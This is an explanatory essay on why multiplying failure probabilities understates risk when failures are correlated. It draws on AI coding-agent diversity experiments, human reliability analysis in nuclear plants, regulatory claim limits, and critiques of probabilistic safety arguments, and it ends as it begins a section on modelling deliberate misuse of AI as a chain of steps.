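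The experiment covered five agent systems (Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode) and 23 models. Each model tried to write the program once each in Python, Rust and Pascal, for 69 attempts in total. As in 1986, a program had to pass 200 tests. Ron and colleagues excluded 21 attempts, of which 12 never produced the required file, five crashed at once and four gave wrong answers. They ran the other 48 programs on one million random inputs.

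Twenty-seven of the 48 programs never failed, and the worst failed 10,469 times. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. The difference was 29 standard deviations.

The agents' programs failed together 3.7 times as often as predicted, compared with ten times for the students' programs, but this does not show that the agents' programs were more independent. The worst program failed so often that it would be involved in about 85 of the 115 expected coincidences. The other 47 programs were expected to fail together on about 30 inputs but did so on at least 419. The ratio of actual to predicted coincidences was also higher within each language, ranging from 17 for Python to 155 for Pascal.

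Most of the failures came from two of the 15 conditions, both of which test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle through all three points. If the points are almost in a line, that circle is far larger than the smallest one that contains them, and the program wrongly reports that they do not fit. Ron and colleagues attribute many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Difficulty seems to have mattered more than ambiguity, since they attribute only one smaller group of faults, concerning angles, to unclear wording.

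Changing the language or the agent gave little protection. Among pairs of programs that both failed at least once, Ron and colleagues compared the inputs on which each failed:

| Pairs of programs | Pairs compared | Pairs that failed on exactly the same inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the same agent system | 52 | 34 (65%) |
| Written by different agent systems | 158 | 87 (55%) |
| Written in different languages | 146 | 81 (55%) |

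The last row overlaps with the other two, since two programs can differ in both language and agent. A project manager might specify these differences to force diversity, but in more than half the pairs both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Ron and colleagues list shared training data among the possible reasons. Their experiment used one specification and one attempt per combination of model and language, so another specification or another run could give different figures.

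Ron and colleagues are still optimistic about voting. They tried all 17,296 possible groups of three programs. On average, a single program failed 387 times and a group failed 131 times. The worst program failed 10,469 times, and the worst group failed 419 times. They call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

Much of the threefold improvement is due to one bad program, which accounted for 56 per cent of all the failures. Without it, a single program would have failed about 173 times on average, not far above the average for a group. Protection against one unusually bad program is still worth having, and Littlewood and colleagues describe diversity as insurance against that risk. But voting could not correct the circle mistake when two of the three programs had made it.

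A single well-chosen program would have done as well as the best groups. All 11 accepted programs from Codex processed the million inputs without failing. Ron and colleagues could identify them because they had a reference program that supplied the right answers, which a team writing new software would not have.

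## Strings of human errors

Programs written by separate teams fail together on hard inputs. The people in a control room are linked more closely than those teams, because they talk to one another, read the same instruments and follow the same procedures.

Suppose the storage tank had no automatic switches and relied on its control-room crew. When an alarm warns of a high level, the crew can stop the pump, close the inlet valve or divert the liquid to a spare tank, and any one of these prevents an overflow. If the crew fails at each task once in 100 times, multiplying the three failure rates gives a one-in-a-million chance of failing at all three. But a crew that thinks the alarm is false will probably do none of them.

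### Why one error makes the next more likely

Human reliability analysis estimates how often people fail at the tasks a plant depends on. NRC's *Good Practices for Implementing Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* (NUREG-1792) lists links that analysts should look for between tasks. The same people may be responsible for both tasks, or the tasks may come so close together that one interpretation of events carries over. Both tasks may rely on the same instrument or on neighbouring steps of one procedure. The basis for one decision may also influence a later one, as when a supervisor decides to wait and everyone else waits too.

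An error can also change the conditions for the next task. *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, from a course for the NRC (Kelly and Boring, 2009), gives the examples of a failure that makes the next task harder and one that leaves the operator extremely anxious. But an error can make the next one less likely if it sets off a warning that makes people more careful.

Kelly and Boring said that stress creates dependence if it changes how people behave across tasks, for example if stressed operators leave decisions to the shift supervisor that they would normally make themselves, but not if it merely makes every task more error-prone. This distinction works if the analyst knows how stressed the crew will be. If stress varies between accidents and the analyst uses average error rates, stress correlates the errors in the same way that foaming liquid correlated the switch failures.

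Real accidents often combine several of these links. *Use of Minimum Bounds for Joint Human Error Probabilities in PRA* (Presley, Parry and colleagues, 2016) cites a review of 35 events at nuclear plants, most of which involved six to 12 failures that were not significant individually. Weak command and control, poor maintenance and inadequate procedures were among the most common problems. The same weaknesses can affect equipment, so a crew's errors may not be independent of the equipment failures it has to respond to.

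### The five levels of THERP

The usual formulas for dependence come from the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Alan Swain and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories developed for the NRC. Its 1983 handbook gives five levels of dependence. In the formulas below, k is the probability that a person fails a task that is independent of the previous one. The table shows how likely the person is to fail a task after failing the previous one, and applies the result to the three tasks at the tank.

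| Dependence | Probability of failing at the next task | Value if k = 0.01 | Probability of failing at all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 0.01 | 1 in a million |
| Low | (1 + 19k)/20 | 0.0595 | 3.5 in 100,000 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k)/7 | 0.151 | 2.3 in 10,000 |
| High | (1 + k)/2 | 0.505 | 2.6 in 1,000 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 in 100 |

At low dependence, for example, the last column is 0.01 × 0.0595 × 0.0595 = 0.000035. The calculation uses the same level of dependence for both later tasks.

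If an overfill occurs once every ten years, low dependence gives an overflow frequency of 3.5 in a million per year, which meets the NRC's guideline of one in 100,000 for "highly unlikely". Moderate dependence gives 2.3 in 100,000, which exceeds it. An analyst's choice between two adjacent levels can therefore determine whether the crew's actions are enough to meet the guideline.

All five formulas have the same form:

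P(next task fails after a failure) = w + (1 - w)k

The weight w is 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. If two tasks have the same overall failure rate, w is also the correlation coefficient ρ between their failures, so "low" dependence means a correlation of 0.05. The formula also limits how much a reliable second task can help. Even if k is almost zero, a crew that has failed once will fail again at least one time in 20 at low dependence and one time in two at high dependence.

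### Where the weights came from

*Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) reports that the THERP handbook gave no documented basis for its weights and recommended revising them as data became available. Analysts have used them unchanged for more than 40 years.

Yang and Park tried to estimate the weights from an experiment in which students operated a simplified reactor simulator. They used students because professional operators rarely made mistakes on it. For each pair of tasks, they measured how often students who failed the first task also failed the second, and compared that rate with an assumed basic error rate of one in 1,000. The weights for eight example pairs ranged from about 20 to 100 per cent, all above THERP's value for moderate dependence.

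These results are preliminary and probably too high for typical pairs. Each example is based on one or two joint failures in 12 to 16 trials, and a pair with no joint failures would have had a weight of zero. The weights also depend on the assumed basic error rate for the second task, which was one in 1,000. Students failed at the first task of these pairs in 6 to 33 per cent of trials. If their basic error rate for the second task was one in ten, the lowest weight would fall from 20 to 11 per cent.

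The experiment also cast doubt on the common practice of treating similarity between tasks as a sign of dependence when choosing the level. Dependence was weaker when students used different parts of the display, as that practice assumes, but stronger when the two tasks required different kinds of thinking. Yang and Park suggest that a diagnosis and the action that follows it may be one continuous task.

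### Choosing a level

Many American nuclear plants use software from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI). EPRI's *Establishing Minimum Acceptable Values for Probabilities of Human Failure Events* (2010) shows the software's decision tree. For each pair of actions, the analyst answers questions about whether they share a crew, cues and a location, how close together in time they are, whether there are enough people, and how stressful the situation is. The answers lead to one of the five levels of dependence.

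NUREG-1792 says that analysts should generally assume very high or complete dependence between tasks if nearly all of the links it lists are present. The same crew does all three tasks at the tank, from the same control room, in response to the same alarm and within the same few minutes. If the tasks also share a procedure, the crew's chance of failing at all three is close to one in 100, and the second and third tasks add little protection.

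The NRC's numbers do not always match THERP's. For low to moderate dependence, the NRC expects the next error to be three to ten times as likely as if the errors were independent. For a task with an error rate of 1 in 1,000, THERP's formula for low dependence makes the next error 51 times as likely.

A more basic problem, according to EPRI, is that the method applies the same weight whatever the cause of the first error. An operator who turns the wrong valve may notice and get the next step right, but one who has misunderstood the accident may get every step wrong until something corrects the misunderstanding. EPRI argued that analysts should start from the cause, as they do for common-cause failures in equipment. A newer NRC model, published in 2021, moves in this direction by accounting for how the first failure changes the situation in which people attempt later actions.

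### The floor on joint error probability

Analysts have also set a minimum, or floor, on the probability that people make all the errors in a sequence. A 2004 draft of NUREG-1792 illustrated the danger of multiplying error probabilities without checking for dependence. If four errors are each given a supposedly cautious probability of one in ten, their product is one in 10,000, which may make the sequence's frequency low enough for the computer model to discard it. An important accident may then be missing from the analysis without anyone noticing.

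In the final version, published in 2005, the NRC suggested that the combined probability of all the human errors in one sequence should not be below about one in 100,000 "unless otherwise justified". It reasoned that analysts could hardly rule out causes they do not usually model, such as an operator having a heart attack. For the tank, this minimum would raise the result for independent errors from one in a million to one in 100,000. The result for low dependence is already higher, so it would not change.

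Analysts also distrusted very low products of error probabilities because plants cannot collect enough data on how crews behave in severe accidents, so the estimates depend on models, simulator exercises and expert judgement. Some also felt that any crew's reliability must have a limit, even if nobody knew what it was. EPRI described the floor on these products as a placeholder for causes that nobody has thought of. Presley and colleagues added that the quality of dependence analysis varied widely between plants, so a reviewer might have little confidence in a very low number.

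### Objections to the floor

Critics of the floor mainly object that its value is arbitrary and that it can distort the results. Some later guidance relaxed the floor to one in a million, but Presley and colleagues say that neither that value nor the original has a particular technical basis. Both are convenient because they match common decision thresholds.

Three of the six American utilities that replied to EPRI's survey for its 2010 report set no minimum probability for combinations of human errors. The others used minimums between one in 100,000 and five in ten million. EPRI thought the NRC might have meant its figure as a prompt to check for missed dependence between errors, but many people treated it as an absolute limit.

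Presley and colleagues show that applying the floor can count one cause twice. Suppose two combinations of errors can each turn the same initiating event into an accident, and the analyst raises the probability of each to the floor of one in 100,000. The total is then two in 100,000. But if the floor represents the chance that an operator has a heart attack, which would cause both combinations at once, the correct total is one in 100,000. With many combinations, the overestimate can be much larger.

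A floor can also give the same probability to an accident that the crew has two or three chances to stop and one that it has four or five chances to stop. Managers use these results to decide what operators should practise, so they may direct training to the wrong accidents. The floor also does not identify a cause, so it does not show what to improve. EPRI reported that the floor had moved some findings out of the lowest risk category in the NRC's assessments of events at shut-down reactors.

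The double counting is a modelling fault that analysts can correct by using one shared event for both combinations. The arbitrariness is harder to avoid, because removing the floor means assuming that unknown causes have a probability of zero, and zero has no better technical basis than one in 100,000.

Presley and colleagues proposed using the floor as a test instead. The analyst calculates the risk without the floor, then again with a floor of, for example, one in 100,000 or one in a million. If the difference could affect a decision, the analyst examines the accidents responsible for it and describes in detail what the crew would see and do. The decision-makers can then judge whether the low number is believable.

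### Starting from a shared cause

*Completion of EPRI Credible Dependent Failure Mechanisms (CDFM) Methodology* (Thornsbury, Julius and colleagues, 2026) describes how the replacement for EPRI's dependence method works. EPRI began work on it in 2021 and published the final version in 2025. Under the older practice, analysts searched the computer model's results for cut sets with several human errors and assumed full dependence unless they could justify something lower. The search could produce tens of thousands of combinations and usually had to wait until the rest of the risk assessment was finished.

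In the new method, analysts group actions before the model produces any cut sets. Some groups contain actions with the same safety goal, such as removing heat from the reactor. Others contain actions that keep one support system running, such as the cooling water that several other systems need. Analysts then adjust the groups until they can treat them as independent of each other. A change of shift, a different goal or a successful action between two errors can support treating the groups as independent.

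For every group, the analyst must write a narrative of a common failure that could defeat all its actions. This is usually a failure of thinking, such as a wrong diagnosis, rather than a slip of the hand. If the narratives of two groups share a cause, the analyst may need to merge the groups. Unlike a floor, a narrative can also suggest a remedy, such as better training or a clearer procedure.

There are two ways to put a probability on the shared failure:

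- **Use the lowest individual value.** The analyst takes the probability of a cognitive failure, meaning a failure to notice, understand or decide, for each action in the group and uses the smallest. This is suitable if the analyst has estimated all the actions in similar detail and the action with the smallest value could fail in the way the narrative describes. As a rough test, the values should differ by no more than a factor of ten.
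- **Estimate the shared failure directly.** The analyst applies the method used for the individual actions to the group as a whole. This works for any group.

If the direct estimate shows almost no way for the whole group to fail, the analyst adds the possibility that the crew has the wrong priorities and is busy with some other problem. EPRI recommends a probability of 5 in 100,000 if the crew has more than an hour to recover, and 5 in 10,000 if it has less. The probability is lower for the longer period because extra staff and the emergency team could arrive and correct the mistake.

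The complaint about arbitrariness applies to these values too. Thornsbury and colleagues started from the value of one in 100,000 in EPRI's 2010 guidance on floors and raised it to 5 in 100,000 because the uncertainty is large. The shorter-term figure is ten times that.

Analysts add a failure shared by several human errors to the fault tree beside each error, as they do with common-cause events for equipment. They also add a residual event that can defeat almost any of the crew's actions after an accident begins. This event represents dependence between errors that the method has missed, and its probability sets a minimum for the combined probability of a string of errors.

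### The pump seal example

Thornsbury and colleagues demonstrate the method on the seals of a reactor's coolant pumps. The seals need cooling, and without it they can leak reactor coolant. Part of the cooling comes from charging pumps, which inject water through the seals. The analysts found seven actions that could protect the seals:

| Action | Minutes available | Probability of cognitive failure | Total probability of failure |
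|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the coolant pumps before serious leakage | 30 | 0.00014 | 0.00057 |
| Start a cooling-tower fan | 30 | 0.00044 | 0.00093 |
| Stop the coolant pumps early, to minimise leakage | 16 | 0.0014 | 0.0018 |
| Start the standby cooling-water pump | 13 | 0.0020 | 0.0037 |
| Start an alternative charging pump | 10 | 0.027 | 0.035 |
| Switch the charging pump to another water tank | 10 | 0.027 | 0.035 |
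| Open an alternative charging path | 10 | 0.027 | 0.035 |

The analysts used judgement to choose these seven actions. The fan mainly controls the temperature of another water system and is only indirectly connected with the seals, but they included it because it did not fit better with any other action. They left out another action because it came before the reactor shut down, and they expected the shutdown to make the crew think afresh.

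If an accident required all seven actions to fail, multiplying their total failure probabilities would give about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶. No one could defend a probability that low for a single crew with at most half an hour.

The cognitive failure probabilities differ by a factor of almost 200, so the analysts estimated the shared failure directly. They found no common instrument or procedural step whose failure would mislead the crew about every action. Several clear alarms made it very unlikely that the crew would overlook the problem. The analysts dismissed deliberate violations because the plant had run for over 30 years with well-controlled practices, though the "no reason or motive" test for fuel plants would require a fuller argument about motive. The remaining possible cause was misplaced priorities, which they gave a probability of 5 in 10,000 because the crew had less than an hour.

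The lowest cognitive failure probability in the group is 1.4 in 10,000. Thornsbury and colleagues consider this value acceptable too, despite the wide range, because the action it comes from could fail in much the same way. The crew might miss the step for stopping the pumps while concentrating on another part of the procedure. The researchers leave the final choice to a comparison with other results and with experience. At the H.B. Robinson nuclear plant, for example, a crew dealing with a fire ignored the loss of seal cooling.

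Under the higher estimate, the shared failure is more than three times as likely as any cognitive failure in the most reliable action. This is possible only because the estimate for that action left out misplaced priorities, which the method used for individual actions does not include.

The result is also close to what full dependence would give. If the individual totals are right, the crew cannot fail at all seven actions more often than it fails at the most reliable one, which happens 5.7 times in 10,000. Within this group, the new method therefore saves work but hardly lowers the estimated risk.

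### What the reviewers asked for

In April 2026, peer reviewers found no fundamental flaws in the method. They asked for more documentation of the technical basis for identifying groups, because identifying groups is the method's central and most novel step. They considered the method applicable to all hazard types and plant operating states, but suggested more testing and guidance for external hazards such as earthquakes, where analysts often estimate human error by applying multipliers. EPRI has committed to providing the documentation and expects a further review to check it.

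The request about grouping matters because the new method changes the effect of overlooking a link between errors. The older practice treated two errors as fully dependent until someone justified a lower level, so an overlooked link usually left the estimate too high. The new method treats actions in different groups as independent, so an overlooked link makes the estimate too low. The older practice is more cautious in principle, but an analyst with tens of thousands of combinations to review may not examine any of them closely. The new method gives reviewers a much shorter list of causes to challenge.

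The residual event is the main protection against a link that both the analyst and the reviewers miss. If two groups each have a shared failure with a probability of 5 in 10,000, and these failures are independent, the probability of both occurring is 2.5 in ten million. A residual event with the NRC's suggested value of one in 100,000 would be 40 times as likely, so it would account for almost all of the estimated probability of losing both groups.

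## How much confidence an argument for independence can support

EPRI's residual event allows for links between human errors that analysts have missed. Analysts can also miss links between equipment failures or make other mistakes in a safety case. When an operator calculates that the storage tank will overflow once in ten million years, the figure holds only if the argument behind it is sound.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

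Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, divide the probability of an accident into two parts:

P(accident) = P(accident if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(accident if flawed) × P(flawed)

A risk calculation normally gives only the first of these probabilities. In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If a reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report is seriously flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the reader's estimate should be just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

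For the tank, suppose that the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that the risk of an overflow is 1 in 100 per year if it is:

0.0000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00001 per year

The total risk is about one in 100,000, and 99 per cent of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. A fourth independent switch would reduce the stated risk to one in a billion but lower the total by only about 1 per cent.

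The risk if the argument is flawed is usually the hardest number to estimate. If the tank's operator is wrong only about independence, the worst case is that the switches always fail together, which gives one overflow in 1,000 years. The total is then about one in 900,000 per year. The risk would be as high as 1 in 100 only if the operator had made a further mistake, such as assuming a low failure rate for switches that actually fail one time in ten. Other flaws would hardly matter. A reviewer learns more by listing plausible flaws and working out the risk from each than by choosing one number for all of them.

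Ord and colleagues argue that extra uncertainty about an extremely low stated risk should raise the estimate rather than lower it, because practically any other value is higher. They add that even if there is a 90 per cent chance that they are wrong and readers should accept such reports at face value, the one-in-a-billion risk in their example still rises to about one in ten million.

### How often careful arguments fail

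An argument can go wrong in its theory, its model or its calculations. In the tank example, a misplaced decimal point is a calculation error, and a fault tree that omits the shared power supply is a model error. Ord and colleagues give the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 as an example of a model error. The designers predicted a yield of four to eight megatons but got 15, because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium.

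Nobody has reliable statistics on errors in risk assessments, so Ord and colleagues use figures from other fields. Hospital staff give the wrong dose in about 1 to 2 per cent of drug administrations. One statistical model suggests that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all papers received the scrutiny given to those in leading journals. These figures make a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw look plausible, but they may not apply to safety cases, which are a different kind of document and have their own reviewers.

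A closer comparison is the safety assessment for a particle collider at Brookhaven in New York. Physicists calculated a risk of less than two in a billion per year that it would produce a form of matter that could destroy the Earth. The calculation had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error in each would give a 0.3 per cent chance of error overall. After the collider had run for five years, two researchers found that the assessment was flawed because it relied on the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would be alive to observe the alternative. Their corrected calculation put the risk below one in a trillion. The collider was apparently safe despite the flawed argument, so a high rate of flawed arguments does not by itself imply a high rate of accidents.

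Some stated probabilities are far smaller. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke at a conference of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that black holes from the Large Hadron Collider would cause a disaster. Any realistic chance of a mistake is much larger than that. The analysis Mangano published with Steven Giddings gave no probability. It offered three arguments in succession, each in case the previous one was wrong.

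### A second line of evidence

Suppose the tank's operator has two arguments for the figure of one in ten million, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. The figure holds if either is sound, and the risk is 1 in 100 per year if both are flawed. The benefit of the second argument depends on how often it is flawed when the first one is:

| Chance that the second argument is flawed if the first is | Overflow frequency |
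|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (independent) | About 1 in 9 million per year |
| 1 in 10 | About 1 in 900,000 per year |
| Certain | About 1 in 100,000 per year |

Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, examine such two-legged arguments. Each leg has assumptions and evidence that together support a claim. In their example, a protection system handles 4,603 test demands without failing. This gives 99 per cent confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands, provided that the test demands are independent and representative of real ones. If the analyst is only 99 per cent sure of that assumption, and cautiously treats the claim as false whenever the assumption is, the remaining doubt is

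0.01 × 0.99 + 0.01 ≈ 0.02

Doubling the number of successful tests would reduce the first term to about 0.0001, but the total would still be just over 1 per cent, because more evidence of the same kind cannot remove doubt about the assumption it depends on.

A different kind of evidence might. Bloomfield and Littlewood call two legs independent if their doubts multiply, so that two legs giving 90 per cent confidence each would give 99 per cent together. They think this is unlikely in practice. On the tank, one leg could be a series of switch tests in clean water and the other an engineer's analysis of the design. If neither considers foam, both assume that the liquid will not foam. Suppose each leg leaves 10 per cent doubt, half of it from this shared assumption. The doubt after combining them is

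0.05 + 0.95 × (0.05 ÷ 0.95)² ≈ 0.053

or about 5 per cent, instead of the 1 per cent that independent legs would leave.

Two teams may also analyse the same evidence without talking to each other, much as separate teams can each write their own version of a program. Both teams may still go wrong on the same difficulty. Bloomfield and Littlewood cite a study of physical constants, such as the speed of light, which found that physicists had overstated the accuracy of their measurements for more than a century despite checking one another's work.

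The safety case for the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England used a two-legged argument for the software that shuts down the reactor. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023) still calls for two legs. The operator must show that the developers worked to a high standard, and an independent team must examine the finished system. If the independent team finds a significant number of faults, those faults also cast doubt on the evidence of good development, so correcting them is not enough to restore the original argument.

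### An uncertain failure rate

Even if no shared cause affects the three switches, multiplying their average failure probabilities underestimates the chance that all of them fail when that probability is uncertain. Let p be the probability that each switch fails. If the switches fail independently for any given value of p, all three fail with probability p³. An analyst who is unsure of p has to average p³ over the possible values, and this average is larger than the cube of the average p. For two switches, the average of p² exceeds the square of the average p by the variance of p. Eckhardt and Lee's formula for separately written programs has the same form, but its variance comes from variation between inputs instead of uncertainty about the switches.

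Suppose the switches are a new model. The analyst thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that they are good, failing 5 times in 1,000 demands, and a 10 per cent chance that they are poor, failing 55 times in 1,000. The average probability of failure is 0.9 × 0.005 + 0.1 × 0.055 = 0.01, the figure used for the tank so far.

| Quality of the switches | Analyst's probability | Overflow frequency |
|---|---|---|
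| Good | 90% | About 1 in 80 million per year |
| Poor | 10% | About 1 in 60,000 per year |
| Average of the two frequencies | | About 1 in 600,000 per year |

The average frequency is almost 17 times the original figure of one in ten million. The failures are not independent from the analyst's point of view, because one switch failing a test raises the probability that the model is poor from 10 to 55 per cent and the probability that the next switch fails from 1 to 3.25 per cent.

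The analyst does not know whether the true frequency is one in 80 million or one in 60,000. Foaming liquid is a different problem, because it would make the switches fail together no matter how well the analyst knew their average failure rate. Testing more switches of the same model would settle which frequency is correct. Buying three different models would also help, unless the analyst's doubts concern something all three share.

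### Limits on what an operator may claim

ONR limits the reliability that operators may claim, whatever their calculations show. The 2014 edition of its safety assessment principles, which the 2026 draft is due to replace, says that operators should generally claim no better than one common-cause failure in 100,000 demands. ONR judges this to be the best figure that data and analysis can support for a simple system. A complex or novel system may need a limit of one in 10,000 or one in 1,000.

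ONR's *Safety systems* (2024) and its guide to computer-based systems give more specific limits:

| Type of safety system | Best claim normally accepted |
|---|---|
| Complex technology, without a strong justification | Fails in 3 of 10 demands |
| Shares components with equipment that is not a safety system | Fails in about 1 of 10 demands |
| Redundant but not diverse | Fails in 1 of 10,000 demands |
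| A single computer-based system with a full justification | Fails in 1 of 10,000 demands |

An operator who claims that a system without diversity will fail less than once in 1,000 demands must justify the lack of diversity. In exceptional cases, ONR may consider a claim of one failure in 100,000 demands. ONR gives no credit for a safety system that might depend on the fault it is supposed to protect against, unless the operator shows that the dependence cannot stop the system from working.

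If the storage tank were at a British nuclear site, its operator could not claim that three identical switches fail together only once in a million demands. The lowest rate the operator could claim is one in 10,000 demands, which gives an overflow frequency of one in 100,000 per year. Adding more identical switches would not change that frequency.

Like the floor on human error, these limits allow for unidentified causes, but the numbers can be criticised as arbitrary. ONR's older principles allow a better claim if good data accumulate, and the 2026 draft's principle on common-cause failure gives no figure.

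An operator who needs a lower probability has to add a diverse system. But multiplying one in 10,000 for the switches by one in 100 for a weighing device also assumes that the two systems fail independently of each other. ONR asks for a detailed analysis of common causes when the combined claim is between one in 10,000 and one in a million. It warns that claims below one in a million are very difficult to demonstrate, and wants designers to avoid depending on systems that need them wherever possible.

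### What a chain of events leaves out

All these corrections take the failure chain as given. Leveson (2004), in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, argues that a chain is often the wrong description. Analysts decide where the chain begins and which events to include. They tend to choose component failures and human errors close to the accident and leave out the management decisions that made those events likely.

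Leveson's example is the 1984 disaster at Bhopal in India. Cost cutting and political pressure had led the plant's owners to eliminate refrigeration, postpone maintenance and reduce the workforce. A maintenance worker then left out a safety disc while washing pipes. In her view, something else would have triggered an accident if that had not happened.

Cost cutting at the storage tank could have a similar effect. Suppose staff cuts lead to three overfills in ten years instead of one, and reduced maintenance makes each switch fail one time in ten instead of one in 100. Even if the switches still fail independently, the tank now overflows about once in 3,300 years, 3,000 times the rate given in the safety case. An analyst could add "poor management" to the fault tree as a common cause, but nobody has a reliable failure rate for it, and the plant may deteriorate gradually without any single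 decision that counts as a failure.

Leveson also describes accidents in which no component fails. When the first Ariane 5 rocket and the Mars Polar Lander were lost, the components behaved as designed but their combined behaviour was dangerous, so there were no component failure probabilities to multiply. Redundancy can cause problems of this kind. A NASA experimental aircraft used two versions of its control software, which worked perfectly in flight tests, and every software problem in those tests came from the system that managed the redundancy.

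The sociologist Charles Perrow, who coined the term "system accident" for such events, argued more broadly in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that if a system is complex and its parts affect one another quickly, some failures will combine in ways nobody foresaw. Adding safeguards makes the system more complex and creates further combinations. On this view, lists of failure chains are least complete for complex systems with fast interactions, which need them most.

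### Rates that nobody can observe

John Downer, a sociologist who has studied aircraft certification, argues that engineers cannot test a system for long enough to observe the extremely low failure rates they claim. They instead calculate those rates from the reliability of redundant parts, assuming that the parts fail independently. They cannot test for long enough to confirm that independence either, so they infer it from their understanding of the design, which may be wrong.

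To show with 99 per cent confidence that all three of the tank's switches fail together no more than once in a million demands, engineers would need to observe about 4.6 million demands without a joint failure. If each tank overfilled once every ten years, 10,000 identical tanks would take 4,600 years to produce that many demands. Artificial tests would be quicker, but they would reproduce the real liquid, wear and maintenance only as well as the engineers understood them.

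Smaller, more common failures can still provide evidence against independence, and Ord and colleagues recommend checking whether a risk estimate also predicts the right number of them. Suppose companies collect results from 10,000 tests, each on a set of three switches. If the failures are independent, about three pairs of switches should fail together. If the liquid foams as in the earlier example, about 30 pairs should. A result near 30 would refute the claim of independence long before a tank overflowed. A result near three would be reassuring, but it would not rule out a rare cause that disables all three switches in a set.

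### What probabilistic analysis is for

Defenders of probabilistic analysis can accept much of this criticism because they use the numbers for more than prediction. EDF Energy's *Level 1 PSA*, part of the safety documentation for a British reactor design, says that engineers used probabilistic studies during design to optimise the plant's systems and balance them against one another. ONR treats probabilistic analysis as a complement to design basis analysis because the probabilistic work uses best estimates instead of pessimistic assumptions and describes the risk from the whole plant.

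A comparison between two safeguards can be reliable even when the estimated failure frequencies are not. The tank's beta factor might be anywhere from 1 to 10 per cent, which puts the overflow frequency between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 per year. Across that range, an independent weighing device would help far more than a fourth identical switch. Even if the extra switch halved the risk and the weighing device failed one time in ten when the switches had failed together, the weighing device would still be the better choice.

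A rough estimate may still be better than the alternative. Early critics attacked the common-cause figures in the WASH-1400 reactor study, and Joel Yellin of the Rand Corporation called the method behind them "extremely weak". According to Stott and colleagues, analysts developed the beta-factor model and its successors in the following years, and NASA returned to probabilistic methods after losing the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that people who must decide have to use imprecise and disputed probabilities, since doing nothing is also a choice.

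This defence is convincing when analysts compare designs or look for weak points. It is weaker against Leveson, because a comparison covers only the causes that someone has put in the model. It also does not support dismissing a chain because of its calculated frequency. EDF Energy also cites its studies as reasonable assurance that the reactor meets its safety targets. That assurance depends on the frequencies themselves, not just on how they compare. An error that affects two designs equally may leave their ranking unchanged but can still move a chain across a cut-off.

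## Deliberate misuse of AI as a chain of steps

Nobody in the failure chains described so far wanted the accident. Analysts applying the no-motive test to American fuel plants may even leave out intent to cause harm. Someone who misuses an AI system does intend harm, so an argument that harm requires many unlikely events to coincide has to be made differently.

### What intent changes

Suppose a saboteur disables all three switches and then opens the inlet to make the storage tank overflow. The operator's figure of one in ten million per year no longer applies, because it combines the rates of mistakes and accidental failures. The risk now depends on whether anyone wants to do this, can reach the switches and knows which ones they are.

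Attackers also choose among routes, so a strong barrier on one route may only send them to another. They can also try repeatedly. If each attempt has a 0.24 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 300 independent attempts is slightly more than 50 per cent. Trying again can cost money and risk arrest, though an attacker may also learn something from each failure.

A misuse chain is the series of steps a person must complete to cause harm with the help of an AI system. The analyst multiplies the attacker's chances of success at each step instead of the barriers' chances of failure. As with barriers, treating the steps as independent can give the wrong result if they are correlated.

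### Probabilities for an opponent who chooses

Terrorism analysts debated these problems before anyone applied them to AI. A common formula estimated risk by multiplying threat (the chance of an attack), vulnerability (the chance that it succeeds) and consequence (the damage). In 2008, the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox objected that the formula ignores correlations among the three, which arise because attackers prefer targets where they expect to succeed and do a lot of damage.

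Gerald Brown and Cox took the criticism further in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011). A terrorist, unlike a failing pump, can research several options before choosing one and may know things the defender does not. Even unbiased, well-calibrated experts can therefore give probabilities that differ from the ones the attacker acts on. Brown and Cox recommended decisions that work well under a range of attacker behaviour.

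For example, a defender might have to protect two sites, A and B. An attack succeeds 50 per cent of the time against an unprotected site, 30 per cent with half the available protection and 10 per cent with all of it. The defender's experts think an attacker would be 80 per cent likely to choose site A.

| Where the protection goes | Success rate the experts predict | Success rate if the attacker sees the protection and adapts |
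|---|---|---|
| All to site A | 18% | 50% |
| Half to each site | 30% | 30% |

The experts' forecast favours protecting only site A, which is the worse choice against an attacker who is watching.

Barry Ezell and colleagues had defended probabilistic methods in 2010, as one approach among several, against similar criticism from the US National Academies. The example supports part of their defence, because the objection applies only to the 80 per cent figure. The success rates of 10, 30 and 50 per cent are unaffected, since they are conditional on an attack. Game theory can replace the 80 per cent figure with the assumption that the attacker picks the best available option, in which case dividing the protection is better. But the defender must then know what the attacker wants and can see, and many real attackers do not choose well.

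A safety case can therefore reasonably rely on the claim that people who attempt misuse will rarely succeed. There is much less support for claiming that nobody will attempt it, or that the number of attempts will stay the same after attackers' chances of success improve.

### Dividing misuse into steps

Researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, have adapted the fault trees and event trees of other industries to AI. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, calculate the expected harm from one kind of misuse as

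actors × attempts per actor per year × chance of success × harm per success

They then divide the chance of success into steps. They include a step only if failing at it would end the attempt, and they try not to count one obstacle at two steps.

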